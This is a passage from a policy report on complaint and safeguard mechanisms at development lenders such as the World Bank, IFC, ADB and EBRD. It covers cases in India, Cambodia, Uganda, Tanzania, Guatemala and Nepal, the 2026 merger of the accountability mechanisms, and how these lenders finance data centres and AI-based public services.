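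The villagers lost on that last requirement. In February 2020 the trial court held that the suit was based on conduct in India, where the plant stood, and dismissed it again. The appeals court agreed in July 2021, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. No court decided whether IFC had been negligent. The 2019 ruling removed the lenders' absolute immunity in US courts, but someone harmed by a project abroad will usually face the same obstacle as the villagers.

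### Why a finding of breach does not compel payment

CAO and the Panel determine whether the lender followed its own policies, but they are not courts and cannot order the lender or the borrower to pay anyone. After a finding, management proposes what to do, the board approves it, and the borrower or company has to agree to its part. The lender decides whether to use its contractual remedies to put pressure on the company. By the time an investigation ends, the lender may have paid out the whole loan.

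The lender may also have ended its investment before the harm is remedied. In the Philippines, communities near coal plants complained about a bank through which IFC had helped finance the plants. IFC sold its remaining shares in the bank in 2025, and in October 2026 the complainants were still seeking remedy, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026). The task force counts such cases among CAO's hardest, because IFC has little influence over a former client and would have to decide whether it should repair the harm itself.

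IFC and MIGA addressed this problem in April 2025 with an interim Remedial Action Framework, which they are still testing. It sets out how they will approach harm linked to the projects they support. The task force thought that the framework, IFC's new approach to selling its stakes and the action plan for the Bridge schools might together narrow the disagreements between CAO and IFC over former clients, but it did not expect them to end those disagreements. Complainants still depend on IFC's management and board to act on CAO's findings, because the framework does not give CAO a court's power to enforce them.

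In 2026 the IFC board went further than in the Mundra case and overruled a CAO finding. Borrowers in Cambodia had complained in 2022 about six microfinance lenders that IFC backed. They reported losing land and going short of food, and some said their children had left school to help pay off the debt. CAO concluded that IFC had broken its own sustainability policy. IFC's management argued that the policy covered what people did with their loans, and that separate consumer protection principles covered how lenders issued and collected them.

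IFC (2026) published the board's answer on 24 June. The board found no breach of the policy but approved a "special" plan for the 18 complainants. IFC would hire a facilitator to help them get easier repayment terms and would support a new financial ombudsman in Cambodia. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) reports that Janine Ferretti, the head of CAO, resigned the next day. The board also told CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until the board had discussed the policy. CAO (2026) lists nine such cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda.

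What the villagers at Mundra and the Cambodian borrowers received depended mainly on what IFC was willing to do. The villagers got little despite having a finding of breach, while the borrowers were still offered some help after losing theirs.

### The merger

The boards of the World Bank Group approved the merger on 8 June 2026, two weeks before the Cambodian decision. The World Bank (2026) announced that a single mechanism would handle compliance, mediation and advice, under a director general who reports to the boards. It promised "non-regression", meaning the new rules should not weaken existing protections.

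The task force argued for merging the three bodies because of changes elsewhere in the group, though it had found no crisis in any of them. The World Bank, IFC and MIGA have combined their environmental and social staff, so one team might have to answer to several mechanisms with different rules. The organisations also finance more projects together. CAO, the Dispute Resolution Service and the African Development Bank's mechanism had to jointly mediate a dispute over the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, which took considerable staff time. For a dam in Bhutan, the board had to improvise by giving the case to the Inspection Panel but allowing complainants CAO's longer deadline.

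A merger could also help people find the right office. Many do not know that the World Bank Group backs a project, and those who do must choose between several complaint bodies. The task force found that online searches for how to complain about a World Bank project gave different answers depending on the wording. Some campaigners supported the merger because of the current system's record. The Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability* argues that nobody can keep defending "a system that routinely fails to deliver remedy".

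Opponents worry most about independence. In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger*, Dustin Schäfer of the German campaign group Urgewald complains that the boards published the task force's final report only after they had voted. More than 50 civil society groups have asked for a part in choosing the new head, which CAO's policy already gives them. Bradlow and Hunter wanted two bodies, one for compliance and one for mediation, because they thought a three-member panel could withstand pressure from management better than a single director. CAO, however, thought a structure with two heads could fragment its services. CAO (2026) also warned that changing the rules and the structure at the same time could cause backlogs and weaken protections.

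The Cambodian decision gave the critics a stronger argument. When the Bank announced the merger, it said that "no active or pending cases will be affected". Less than a month later, the board suspended ten of CAO's cases. The merger was not the reason, so the Bank did not strictly break its word, but the suspension showed that the board could exclude a whole subject from CAO's work without changing its written policy. Two advocates for affected communities warn in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that the board could exclude other sectors in the same way.

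As of October 2026, the boards had not yet settled the rules that matter most to complainants, including who can complain and by when, whether the new body can open cases itself, and whether the board must approve its investigations. Ibrahim Pam, who chairs the Inspection Panel, has also been running CAO since July and will do so until the boards appoint a director general (Dabang, 2026, *Nigeria’s Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office*).

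### Who could complain about an AI system?

The pensioner from earlier sections, whose face the identity software rejects, could complain to the Panel if the World Bank financed the system. She would need one other person with the same problem. The two could live at opposite ends of the country, because the Panel's rules require only that they share an interest or concern. A local organisation that hears from many pensioners could find the second person and file the complaint.

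People harmed by a project would find it harder to show what the Bank did wrong, because they would not know whether anyone had tested the software. The Panel can read the Bank's files, but this would help only if the Bank had asked the borrower for test results. The Panel can judge the Bank only against the Bank's binding policies, because the 2025 resolution excludes guidance and good practice notes. If the Bank put its advice on testing AI in a guidance note, staff could ignore it without giving anyone grounds for a complaint.

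The Cambodian case suggests a similar problem at IFC, where management persuaded the board that IFC's safeguards did not cover how a financial firm treated its customers. A company that sells an AI product could make much the same argument about its users. The suspension probably already covers some complaints about AI, such as a borrower's complaint about a microlender that uses AI to decide who gets a loan or to chase late payments. The board has said it will consider whether to cover consumer protection when it updates IFC's Sustainability Framework. The same update could state whether the rules cover harm from digital products.

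People outside the borrowing country have less chance of a hearing from the Inspection Panel. In 2025 the Panel received a complaint about the Rogun dam in Tajikistan from people downstream in Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. It found them eligible, relying on its own precedents for cross-border harm, and recommended an investigation in June, but the board refused. The Times of Central Asia reports that the board accepted only complaints from citizens of the borrowing country, although the written rule concerns where people are and does not mention citizenship. The Panel had registered a complaint from Uzbekistan about the same dam in 2010, as Kun.uz's *“Rivers without Boundaries” criticizes World Bank over dismissal of Rogun concerns* (2025) points out.

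The rule that complainants must be in the borrower's territory works poorly for dams and even worse for software. Ethiopia's identity project, for example, registers refugees. If their fingerprints leaked after they had returned home or moved to another country, they could not complain to the Panel, on the board's reading of the rule. CAO has no such rule, so people abroad might have a better chance of bringing a complaint if a company had borrowed from IFC to build the system. The merged mechanism could adopt either approach, but to honor the promise of non-regression in AI projects, it should at least keep CAO's.

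Many people will never complain because they don't know that an AI system affected them. If a model wrongly marks someone as a fraud risk, that person may see only a letter refusing a benefit. The task force found that even with dams, people often don't know that a development lender is involved, and neither governments nor companies have to tell them that complaint mechanisms exist. A loan agreement could require the borrower to state in the refusal letter that software was used in the decision, who financed it, and where to complain. This would cost little, though it would not help people who never receive a letter.

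CAO's power to open a case without a complaint matters more to them. The Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* defends this power because some people are afraid to complain, and the same reasoning applies to people who do not know they have grounds to. CAO would still need a reason to look, such as a press report, an audit or an incident report from the borrower. The Panel can act without a complaint only if the board or, in special cases, one of its directors asks it to.

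A dangerous model would be even harder to challenge. The Panel accepts complaints about likely future harm, so Nepalese citizens could object to Arun III before the Bank approved it. But complainants must show that the project is likely to affect them "directly". If a government used a loan to deploy a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, any two residents would struggle to show that they were more exposed than anyone else. A request from a director would probably be the most realistic way to bring such a case to the Panel.

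Complaints also have a deadline. The Panel could accept complaints about Ethiopia's identity system until about April 2030, fifteen months after the loan closes, but Ethiopia's covenants run until December 2043. If a software update in 2031 began rejecting more of the pensioners, Ethiopia would still be bound by its covenants with the Bank, but the pensioners could no longer complain to the Panel.

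## How well do safeguard conditions work, and why does enforcement fail?

Complaints reveal individual failures, but they can't show how often safeguards work. To find out, World Bank evaluators rated a large sample of projects in 2010. They concluded that borrowers had usually written good plans for limiting harm, but that Bank staff often failed to check whether anyone carried them out. Later reviews and several disastrous projects suggest that the problem continued after the rules changed.

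### The 2010 review

The World Bank Group's Independent Evaluation Group reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it judges. Its *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010) examines projects approved in the financial years 1999 to 2008. Half of the World Bank's projects in that period had significant social or environmental effects. *Evaluative Directions for the World Bank Group's Safeguards and Sustainability Policies* reports 1,402 such projects, worth $109 billion. The evaluators read project files, visited some of the sites, and questioned staff, borrowers and NGOs.

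| What the evaluators rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparation and appraisal, World Bank | 85 percent satisfactory |
| Environmental assessments and resettlement plans, World Bank | Over 90 percent satisfactory |
| Supervision, World Bank | Inadequate in more than a third of projects |
| Supervision of the highest-risk projects, World Bank | Inadequate in about a fifth |
| Supervision, IFC | Inadequate in more than a quarter |
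| Proof that the project had limited the harm, World Bank | Available for two-thirds of the sample |

The evaluators couldn't tell whether the third of projects in the last row had caused harm, because staff rarely set measurable targets for safeguards or collected the data. Half of the completion reports for medium-risk projects, and a fifth of those for the highest-risk projects, contained no information on how the safeguards had performed.

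The evaluators still concluded that safeguards had helped to avoid or reduce large-scale harm. About three-quarters of the NGOs that answered their survey thought the World Bank Group was doing better than in the 1990s, and 10 percent thought it was doing worse. Some of that improvement may have had little to do with safeguards. Lending for infrastructure and agriculture, the riskiest sectors, fell sharply during the 1990s and began to recover only after 2003, so for several years the Bank had fewer high-risk projects to supervise.

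Safeguards were fairly cheap for borrowers, at about 3 percent of a project's total cost. The evaluators calculated that the benefits exceeded the costs, but they inferred the benefits from the size of the risks because nobody had measured the harm avoided. The cost figure is therefore more reliable than the comparison of benefits and costs.

### Cause and effect

Measuring what safeguards achieve requires comparing similar projects with and without them. The World Bank applies its safeguards to all its investment projects, so this comparison is hard to make. The 2010 review had no control group, so its ratings cannot show what borrowers would have done without the safeguards.

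The political scientist Mark Buntaine studied an earlier step, the decision to lend. *Accountability in Global Governance* (Buntaine 2014) examined civil society complaints about the World Bank's environmental performance, and his book *Giving Aid Effectively* (2016) extended the work to four multilateral development banks. He used case studies, interviews and the banks' own project evaluations to ask whether the banks moved away from the kinds of project that had gone badly in a particular country. They did so only when member governments gathered information about past results and used it to make bad projects harder to approve.

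This is good evidence that oversight can change what a bank finances, but weaker evidence that it reduces harm. A government whose dam caused a scandal may stop asking for dams whatever the lender does, or may build the next one with funding from elsewhere.

Gehring, Kaplan and Wong (2022) compared African regions over time and found no sign that World Bank projects increased armed conflict on average. Researchers can study forests similarly, by using satellite images to compare clearing near a project with clearing in similar forest further away. Both methods can show what a project did to its surroundings, but they can't separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the rest of the project, such as a new road or jobs, unless some otherwise similar projects had weaker rules. An average can also hide a few very bad cases, which safeguards are supposed to prevent.

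The Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* summarises a 2025 evaluation of biodiversity in which the Bank's evaluators used forest-cover data. They were doubtful about offsets, in which a borrower makes up for destroying habitat by protecting or restoring habitat elsewhere. Borrowers increasingly use offsets, but weak capacity, poor transparency and inconsistent implementation limit what they achieve. An offset plan looks complete when the board approves the loan, but the habitat has to survive for decades afterwards.

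In 2018, the World Bank replaced the rules covered by the 2010 review with its Environmental and Social Framework. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank’s Environmental and Social Framework* (2024) is a plan for evaluating the new rules. By July 2024, the new rules applied to 1,546 projects, of which 593 had been running for more than three years. The evaluators planned to compare risk ratings, staffing and borrowers' performance across these projects, survey staff, and look for evidence that the framework had improved results. They scheduled this evaluation and a parallel one of IFC's rules for the financial year ending in June 2026.

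According to the plan, after 2010 the Bank began accrediting its environmental and social specialists, moved responsibility for their budget and set up a central grievance service. It made less progress on measuring results. Six years after the framework took effect, evaluators still had to build a database before they could use the Bank's records of environmental and social performance.

### Counting displaced people

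Resettlement should be the easiest kind of harm to track, because borrowers have to list the people who will lose homes, land or income. In the 2010 review's sample, projects affected about 418,000 people, 41 percent of whom had to move. The review estimated from this that new Bank projects affected an average of 166,500 more people each year.

In March 2015 the Bank published two internal reviews covering more than twenty years of projects involving resettlement. The reviewers found that staff had often kept poor records or none, had not checked that protections were in place, and had failed to recognise some projects as high-risk. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, said the findings "caused me deep concern". Five years earlier, the evaluators had rated over 90 percent of resettlement plans satisfactory. Those ratings were probably fair, but they applied only to the written plans,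 and the Bank didn't know what had happened to many of the people named in them.

A month later the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an estimate, based on the Bank's project records, that projects from 2004 to 2013 had physically or economically displaced about 3.4 million people. That is 340,000 a year, roughly twice the evaluators' figure. The periods differ and infrastructure lending was growing, so some of the gap is probably real growth in displacement. Both figures depend on what borrowers wrote in their plans and include people who lost only some land or income. Neither measures how many of those people received fair compensation, which is what the safeguard is for.

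### Uganda, Tanzania, Guatemala and Nepal

In December 2015 the World Bank cancelled its funding for a $265 million transport project in Uganda. People living along one of the roads, between Kamwenge and Fort Portal, had complained to the Inspection Panel that construction workers were sexually abusing girls, some of whom became pregnant. The workers were employed by a contractor that the government had hired. The Panel found that the Bank had not properly considered what could happen when a large male workforce moved into poor villages, and had supervised the project badly.

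In their article for Inter Press Service, Bradlow and Hunter count the case as a win for accountability. That is fair with respect to the Bank, because the case changed how it works. The Bank published guidance on sexual exploitation in construction projects, and since 2021 it has been able to bar contractors from its projects for two years if they don't meet their obligations to prevent such abuse. But the cancellation came too late for the girls. The Independent Evaluation Group also points out that the Bank's current framework still doesn't mention sexual exploitation explicitly, although several of its standards are relevant. The details are in a good practice note, which the Panel cannot treat as binding.

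In Tanzania, the Bank lent $150 million from 2017 for REGROW, a project to develop tourism in the southern national parks. In 2023 villagers near Ruaha National Park complained of evictions, seized cattle, and killings and rapes by park rangers. The Bank suspended payments in April 2024, when it had reportedly paid out about two-thirds of the money, and the project ended later that year. The Panel found that the Bank had overlooked the risk of resettlement and had not properly supervised its support for an agency with armed rangers. Because the loan paid for things like park roads and equipment, staff had assessed the effects of construction, but the worst alleged harm came from the agency that received the support.

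Similarly, a lender could examine an identity system's software thoroughly and still miss what the police intend to do with it.

The Marlin gold mine in Guatemala shows how a company can satisfy a lender without satisfying the people nearby. IFC lent $45 million for the mine in 2004. Indigenous Maya communities objected that nobody had properly consulted them, and in June 2005 residents of Sipacapa, one of the two municipalities involved, voted overwhelmingly against mining. CAO reported that year that the mine posed no significant risk to Sipacapa's water, but it criticised the consultation, partly because the company's information was too technical for people to judge the risks.

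In 2010 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Guatemala to suspend the mine, but it withdrew the request the following year. The mine kept operating until 2017. Its owner had repaid IFC years earlier, so IFC no longer had a contract to enforce.

The most recent case is in Nepal. On 26 August 2026, an avalanche of rock and ice caused a flood along the border between Nepal and Tibet. By late September the government had recorded 1,450 deaths, and 5,285 people were still missing. International Rivers' *The 2026 Nepal Tragedy and the Urgent Need to Halt High-Risk Hydropower* (2026) reports that the missing included an estimated 500 people connected with Upper Trishuli-1, a $650 million hydropower project whose lenders include the World Bank Group and ADB. This source is a letter to the Bank from campaigners who oppose such projects, so it gives only one side.

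The letter sets out what the lenders knew. Civil society groups had warned in 2017 about sudden floods from glacial lakes, but IFC concluded in 2018 that the risk was low. In 2023, ADB commissioned an independent panel of experts, which also reported to IFC. The panel found that floods in September 2024 had threatened a workers' camp and that a glacial lake flood in 2025 had damaged the project. In May 2025 it recommended a new assessment of climate and disaster risks, but nobody had carried this out by October 2026, two months after the disaster.

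A new assessment might not have predicted this avalanche or got the workers out of its way. Still, the lenders' independent experts on site had seen the warning signs and proposed a next step fifteen months before the disaster, but the lenders had no way to make sure that anyone took it.

### Approval, supervision and self-reporting

World Bank staff have long had more reason to get loans approved than to supervise them. In 1992 an internal review led by Willi Wapenhans, a senior Bank official, blamed the Bank's poor results partly on an "approval culture". It found that borrowers were meeting only 22 percent of the financial covenants in their loan agreements. These covered matters such as electricity prices and company accounts, which the Bank's economists understood well and cared about, so borrowers were unlikely to have kept their promises about villagers any more often.

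The Independent Evaluation Group found in 2010 that staff incentives and unpredictable budgets were limiting supervision. A 2022 evaluation of the Bank's work in conflict zones still found pressure to pay out money, along with expensive supervision and risks to staff safety. This is bad for safeguards because visits cost most in the places where harm is most likely. In the 2010 review, sub-Saharan Africa had the worst record of supervision and East Asia the best.

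IFC has a different incentive because it has to earn money from its investments. The Bretton Woods Project's *IFC Sustainability Framework Review* (2025) argues that this funding model favours financially safe investments over development and safeguards, and that IFC's current review of its rules avoids the subject. Better rules would do little to change this incentive. But this incentive doesn't explain why the World Bank, which lends to governments under a different model, had a higher share of badly supervised projects than IFC in 2010.

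The way the Bank divided supervision explains some of the difference. Safeguard specialists oversaw the high-risk projects, but the Bank left the others to the units that ran them, which the evaluators found contributed to the failures. The middle risk category had also broadened, growing from 37 to 51 percent of projects during the review period. It included both modest and serious risks, so staff had little guidance on which needed attention. The four risk classes the Bank uses today should help.

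Projects whose details were undecided at approval did particularly badly. For these projects, the borrower writes a general framework instead of a plan for a known site, and fills in the details as it chooses subprojects. The details of AI projects are also likely to be undecided at approval. When a board approves a loan for digital services, the ministry may not have chosen a supplier, and the model the supplier eventually offers may not exist yet.

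Preparation matters as well as supervision. Most of the policy violations that the Inspection Panel found between 1995 and 2009 began with poor design, such as an inadequate assessment or too little consultation. About a fifth came from other problems during implementation. These findings are compatible with the evaluators' high ratings for preparation, because the Panel sees only projects that have gone badly enough for someone to complain. Most assessments were good, but the bad ones did a lot of damage, and supervision was the Bank's chance to catch them.

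Much of what supervisors know comes from the borrower. IFC's clients assess their own risks and write annual monitoring reports, and IFC's supervision suffers when these are late or poor. The 2010 review called self-assessment "a point of vulnerability" unless clients publish the results and someone independent verifies them. IFC's newer Performance Standards made clients take more responsibility for safeguards, but supervision was no better than under the old ones. An identity agency that reports its own software's error rate would have the same conflict of interest, and a lender would find it harder to check that rate than to confirm that a village school is missing.

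When a project ends, the World Bank's own staff write the first account of how it went. The Independent Evaluation Group reviews all of these reports but rarely studies an individual project in depth. The group says it produced 33 in-depth assessments of World Bank projects in the 2022 financial year and 6 in 2025, and has since discontinued them in favour of studies of groups of similar projects.

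An evaluation does not guarantee a correction either. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* describes a review of the Bank's responses to environmental evaluations. Managers had promised a workshop or training in five cases, and in four of them it never took place. Both managers and evaluators called the tracking of recommendations a "box-ticking exercise".

### Contractors and local banks

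In the Uganda case, the construction company caused the harm, but Uganda had signed the loan. The Bank could stop paying Uganda, but it had no direct contract with the company, and suspending or cancelling the loan might have hurt the company less than the villagers who needed the road. The later rule on barring contractors addressed this by threatening companies' future business, which works because big construction firms want to keep bidding for Bank-financed contracts. A software company that earns little from such contracts would have less to lose.

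IFC is even further removed from the final borrower when it lends through local banks. In 2012, CAO reviewed 63 of IFC's investments in banks and funds. CAO (2025) reports that the review found IFC had no way to tell whether its clients' risk management systems prevented harm in the projects they financed. IFC could confirm that a bank had a policy, a trained officer and a set of forms, but not whether a village downstream of the bank's customer had clean water. CAO thought fixing this would require a change of culture inside the banks, which a loan condition can't easily produce. It also noted that people harmed by projects financed this way are less likely to complain.

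The same gap exists in supply chains. The 2010 review found IFC's checks inadequate for trade finance and for agricultural companies that buy from many suppliers. When MIGA, the group's insurer, covered a bank's subsidiary, it looked at the parent bank's policies. AI services can have similar supply chains. A ministry might buy from a local firm that builds on a model rented from a foreign developer. A condition that applies only to the local firm will miss any harm that starts in the model.

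### How leverage shrinks

A lender can withhold only what it hasn't yet paid. Suppose it lends $100 million in equal amounts over five years.

| End of year | Paid out | Left to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $80 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $60 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $40 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $20 million |
| 5 | $100 million | Nothing |

After year four, the lender has $20 million left to withhold, however serious the problem. Suppose the borrower needs to spend $30 million of its own money to resettle people properly. For the first three and a half years, the money still to come is more than that. From then on, a borrower that cared only about this loan would do better to let the lender keep the rest.

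In practice the threat weakens sooner, because the borrower has to repay the loan. Losing $20 million of credit costs it much less than losing $20 million in cash, especially if it can borrow elsewhere on similar terms. A lender can threaten a government's other loans for longer, but a similar threat does not deter a company set up for a single project, which may never need the lender again.

Harm also often appears late in a project, when the lender has little money left to withhold. Families have to leave when a reservoir is about to fill, by which time the dam is nearly finished and the lender has paid for most of it. With software, an agency similarly spends most of the money on equipment, licences and registration before pensioners start using the system to collect their payments, and only then finds out how many of them it rejects.

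A lender could keep more leverage by paying more of the money later. If the lender in this example held back $40 million until the borrower had completed resettlement, it could still withhold that sum in year five. But contractors want to be paid for labor and materials as they work, and a poor government may not be able to cover $40 million while it waits. Holding back money also gives staff who are under pressure to disburse a strong incentive to decide that the condition has been met.

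### What the successful cases share

Successes get less attention than scandals, and nobody has drawn a random sample of them. The cases that went comparatively well have some things in common, but the pattern is only suggestive.

In most of these cases, the borrower came under pressure while it still needed the money, as with Nigeria's enrolment software and Gujarat's offer of land to people without title. Polonoroeste and REGROW were suspended late, REGROW in its seventh year.

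The requirement was also specific enough to check. Security specialists could test Nigeria's software, whereas compliance with a requirement to "consult the community" is easy to claim but hard to test, as Marlin showed. The evaluators complained in 2010 that supervisors checked whether borrowers were following the plan instead of whether people were better protected. A good test therefore has to measure the result. For face-matching software, it could set a maximum share of genuine users whom the system may wrongly reject.

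Someone other than the borrower supplied information. In Gujarat, local groups did. In the high-risk projects that the evaluators rated well, the Bank's own specialists more often did, and they had both the time and the authority to follow up. Four-fifths of those projects had adequate supervision, which suggests that lenders can supervise well when they consider a project dangerous enough. AI projects may not benefit from such supervision, because a system that needs no land and displaces nobody will tend to get a lower risk rating, as Nigeria's did.

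The borrower, or at least part of its government, usually had its own reasons to comply, as Nigeria did with its data protection law. The evaluators thought that enforcing compulsory rules had left World Bank borrowers feeling little ownership of the safeguards, and recommended investing more in the borrowers' institutions. An agency will keep testing its software after the loan closes if it wants the software to be accurate, but probably not if it tested only to get paid.

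## What AI do development lenders finance, and on what terms?

Development lenders mainly finance the infrastructure AI runs on, such as data centres and cables, and public services that use some AI. They set detailed terms for the buildings but much less detailed terms for the software. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) has some of the fullest published terms, including binding rules on privacy and cybersecurity. Its AI guidance creates no new duties and does not cover dangerous model capabilities or loss of human control.

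### Cables and data centres

In 2026 ADB announced the Asia-Pacific Digital Highway, through which it hopes to raise $20 billion by 2035. The money is for fibre networks, undersea cables, satellite links, regional data centres and "AI-ready economies", according to the Vietnamese Ministry of Construction's *ADB launches US$70 bln push to connect Asia’s power grids, digital networks*. InsiderPH's *ADB backs $70-B push for Asia power grids, digital links* puts ADB's share at $15 billion, with $5 billion from other financiers.

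This is a modest part of ADB's business. Spread evenly to 2035, the $15 billion would come to roughly $1.5 billion a year. ADB expects to commit an average of about $35 billion a year over the three years starting in 2027, according to Xinhua's *ADB projects 104.5 bln USD in financing for Asia-Pacific* (2026).

Very little of the programme is clearly for AI. The most obvious AI item is a new Center for AI Innovation and Development in Seoul, for which South Korea is providing $20 million, a thousandth of the total. InsiderPH reports that the centre will promote responsible AI and train about 3 million people in digital skills. If the $20 million had to pay for all the training, it would provide less than $7 a person. Some of the data centres will run AI alongside email and banking apps, so AI's exact share would be hard to work out even after they open.

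On 18 June 2026, ADB (2026) launched a digital strategy for 2026 to 2030. Digital Watch's *Asian Development Bank launches digital transformation strategy focused on AI and inclusion* lists its areas as connectivity, digital skills, cybersecurity and privacy, data governance, and responsible use of AI. The Digital Highway is a key part of the strategy. The $20 billion in the headline of Newsbytes.PH's *ADB earmarks $20B for 2026–2030 digital strategy* (2026) has a deadline of 2035, not 2030. Also in June 2026, ADB raised $100 million through its first bond for digital projects. Xinhua's *ADB issues inaugural digital solutions bond* (2026) lists connectivity, cybersecurity, government systems and smart meters among the possible uses.

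IFC lends directly to companies that build data centres. Three recent deals have published amounts.

| Company | Place | IFC's money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raxio | Sub-Saharan Africa | $100 million loan | Agreed in 2025 |
| Evolution | Bangkok | Loan of up to about $150 million | Approved in December 2025, still unsigned in February 2026 |
| YCO | Philippines | Up to $170 million | Awaiting approval in May 2026 |

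Part of Raxio's loan is on cheaper than commercial terms, according to Engineering News' *Raxio secures $100m from IFC to develop sub-Saharan African data centres*. Impact Investor describes the data centres as a platform for AI, cloud computing and digital finance. IFC committed more than $71 billion in the year to June 2025, according to eNCA's *World Bank's IFC ramps up investment amid global uncertainty*. The three deals together come to well under 1 percent of that.

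IFC (2025) proposed to lend up to about $150 million for a 52-megawatt data centre in Bangkok. Early Warning System's *Evolution DC TH (IFC-48198)* (2025), an entry in a database of development bank projects, gives the total cost as $420 million. IFC classified the project as having limited environmental and social risk.

IFC's appraisal covers the rights and housing of migrant construction workers from Myanmar and Cambodia, fire suppression, diesel generators, electronic waste and greenhouse gases. At full capacity the site will use about 565,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and its second phase will need 1,670 cubic metres of water a day. One item in the action plan deals with two unguarded entrances through which children from a nearby school could wander onto the site.

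The company will lease out the finished data centre. Its environmental plan must include requirements for tenants, but IFC's appraisal includes no conditions on what tenants run on their servers. The lack of such conditions matters less for training frontier models, because the largest training campuses now need around a gigawatt, nearly twenty times the Bangkok site's capacity. But 52 megawatts is plenty for running finished models for customers, and the second phase will have liquid cooling, which suits densely packed AI chips.

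IFC's terms are similar for NTT, a Japanese company that it is helping to add 105.6 megawatts of data centre capacity in India. According to IFC's appraisal, NTT has no dedicated complaints channel for neighbours because its data centres do not pose a significant risk to them. That is probably fair for noise and fumes, but software running in the data centres could harm people living anywhere.

*Digitalization, development banks and deficiencies* (2026), an article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, traces this problem to the banks' ideas of accountability, which they developed in response to physical infrastructure. As a result, the banks look for physical risks they can list and for victims who live nearby.

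### Public services, start-ups and funds

AI in public services is usually one part of a larger system. The World Bank's $350 million for Ethiopia's identity system also pays for a data protection commission and security audits, so the total is a poor measure of spending on AI. The same is true of the Nigerian identity project, which the EIB and the French Development Agency helped to finance. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Development finance for digitalisation*, a briefing on sub-Saharan Africa, treats digital identity and digital healthcare as two of the main areas of risk.

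Lenders can also buy a stake in a company. The package IFC (2026) proposed for YCO includes $20 million of quasi-equity, which is something between a loan and shares. AI start-ups would often prefer this to an ordinary loan, because they have few assets to offer as security and may not earn enough to make repayments.

Safeguards can also cover more of a company's business when a lender buys a stake in it. EBRD's *Environmental and Social Policy* (2024) requires a company seeking equity or general-purpose finance to manage the risks of its business activities broadly, whereas the rules apply mainly to the building when EBRD finances a particular one. An AI start-up that sold shares to EBRD would therefore have to consider the harm its products could do, presumably including products it developed later with other investors' money.

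Development lenders also finance technology companies indirectly, through funds. Raxio, for example, had already borrowed from the Emerging Africa and Asia Infrastructure Fund, which several governments support. EBRD requires banks and funds that receive its money to run their own systems for checking what they finance, and tells them in its guidance to include digital risks.

Funds can use the Digital Rights Check, a voluntary online questionnaire with a version for development lenders. It includes questions about the human rights risks of AI and about testing after deployment. DEG, a German lender to private companies, recommends it in guidelines for technology investors. KfW (2024), DEG's parent bank, says the questionnaire helps users ask the right questions but does not provide a definitive risk assessment or binding recommendations.

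CAO found in 2012 that IFC couldn't tell whether its client banks' risk systems prevented any harm. A lender that relied on a fund's own answers to a questionnaire would have the same problem.

### The UN mapping

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) has made the broadest assessment of how lenders handle these risks. Between 2023 and 2024 it mapped digital risks in 3,450 projects supported by nine major multilateral development banks. It also analysed lenders' policies and practices. *Development Finance Institutions and Digital Risks* concludes that the banks have significant and growing exposure to digital risk but do not systematically identify it or take it into account when they design and supervise projects.

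The sample is large enough that a few careless teams are unlikely to explain this finding. It's weaker evidence of actual harm, because a project can carry a risk without anyone being harmed. A clinic's patient database, for example, is a privacy risk even if it never leaks. The mapping also doesn't count AI projects, because digital risk is much broader than AI. An online land register can expose people's names without using machine learning. The mapping ended in 2024, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

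OHCHR mainly recommends that lenders adopt "transparent, systematic and enforceable standards" for digital risks and train staff, clients and partners to apply them. Making the standards enforceable will probably be the hardest part, because the World Bank's Inspection Panel, for example, cannot hold staff to non-binding guidance.

EBRD has taken up some of OHCHR's ideas. In a 2024 policy brief, OHCHR urged multilateral lenders to use tools for assessing digital risk, and EBRD cites the brief for its own definition of digital risk.

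### EBRD's binding policy

EBRD's 2024 policy has applied to most of its projects since January 2025. In *EBRD Safeguards Break New Ground, but Remedy and Accountability Concerns Remain*, Pearson (2025) counts the digital rules among the policy's improvements because EBRD previously had no safeguards against the harms they address. Pearson works for Accountability Counsel, a group that supports communities harmed by financed projects.

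The policy contains a general statement on digital risk and a specific duty for clients. In the statement, EBRD accepts that digitalisation can affect human rights and public health and safety, and commits to considering these effects "in line with national legislation". This commitment is loose and binds EBRD rather than its clients.

The client's duty is in paragraph 17 of the rules on assessment. It applies if the project or the client's business does any of the following:

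- manages digital personal data
- relies significantly on digital services and technologies
- substantially digitalises its services or products

The client must then assess the risks "associated with cybersecurity, data protection and privacy". Almost any AI project would meet at least one of the conditions, but this set of risks is fairly narrow. For example, software that fails to recognise a pensioner's face has not breached her privacy. To have that error assessed, EBRD would have to rely on the policy's wider duties to respect human rights, protect vulnerable people and consider all relevant social risks.

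If the project falls short of the policy, the client and EBRD agree an action plan, which becomes part of the financing agreement. For complex or contentious projects, EBRD may require the client to hire independent experts. The client must also promptly report any change in the project's design or operation that is likely to alter its risks materially. This reporting duty could be especially useful for AI, because a supplier can quickly replace the model behind a service.

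The policy defines a supplier as a company that provides goods, equipment or materials, and a contractor as one that provides works or services for a project. A developer that rents out a model over the internet provides a service, so it looks more like a contractor. Clients must write the relevant rules into their contracts and make sure that contractors meet them.

A frontier developer seems very unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for a medium-sized bank in Georgia. It would probably reply that it sells the same service to everyone and does not work "for a project". But the definition gives EBRD a reason to raise the question with the client.

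Pearson also notes that when a client asks for more money, EBRD must now consider whether the client kept its earlier environmental and social promises. This could give EBRD more influence. Start-ups tend to raise money repeatedly, so the requirement might keep them attentive to those promises for longer than a single loan would, unless private investors offer the next round on easier terms.

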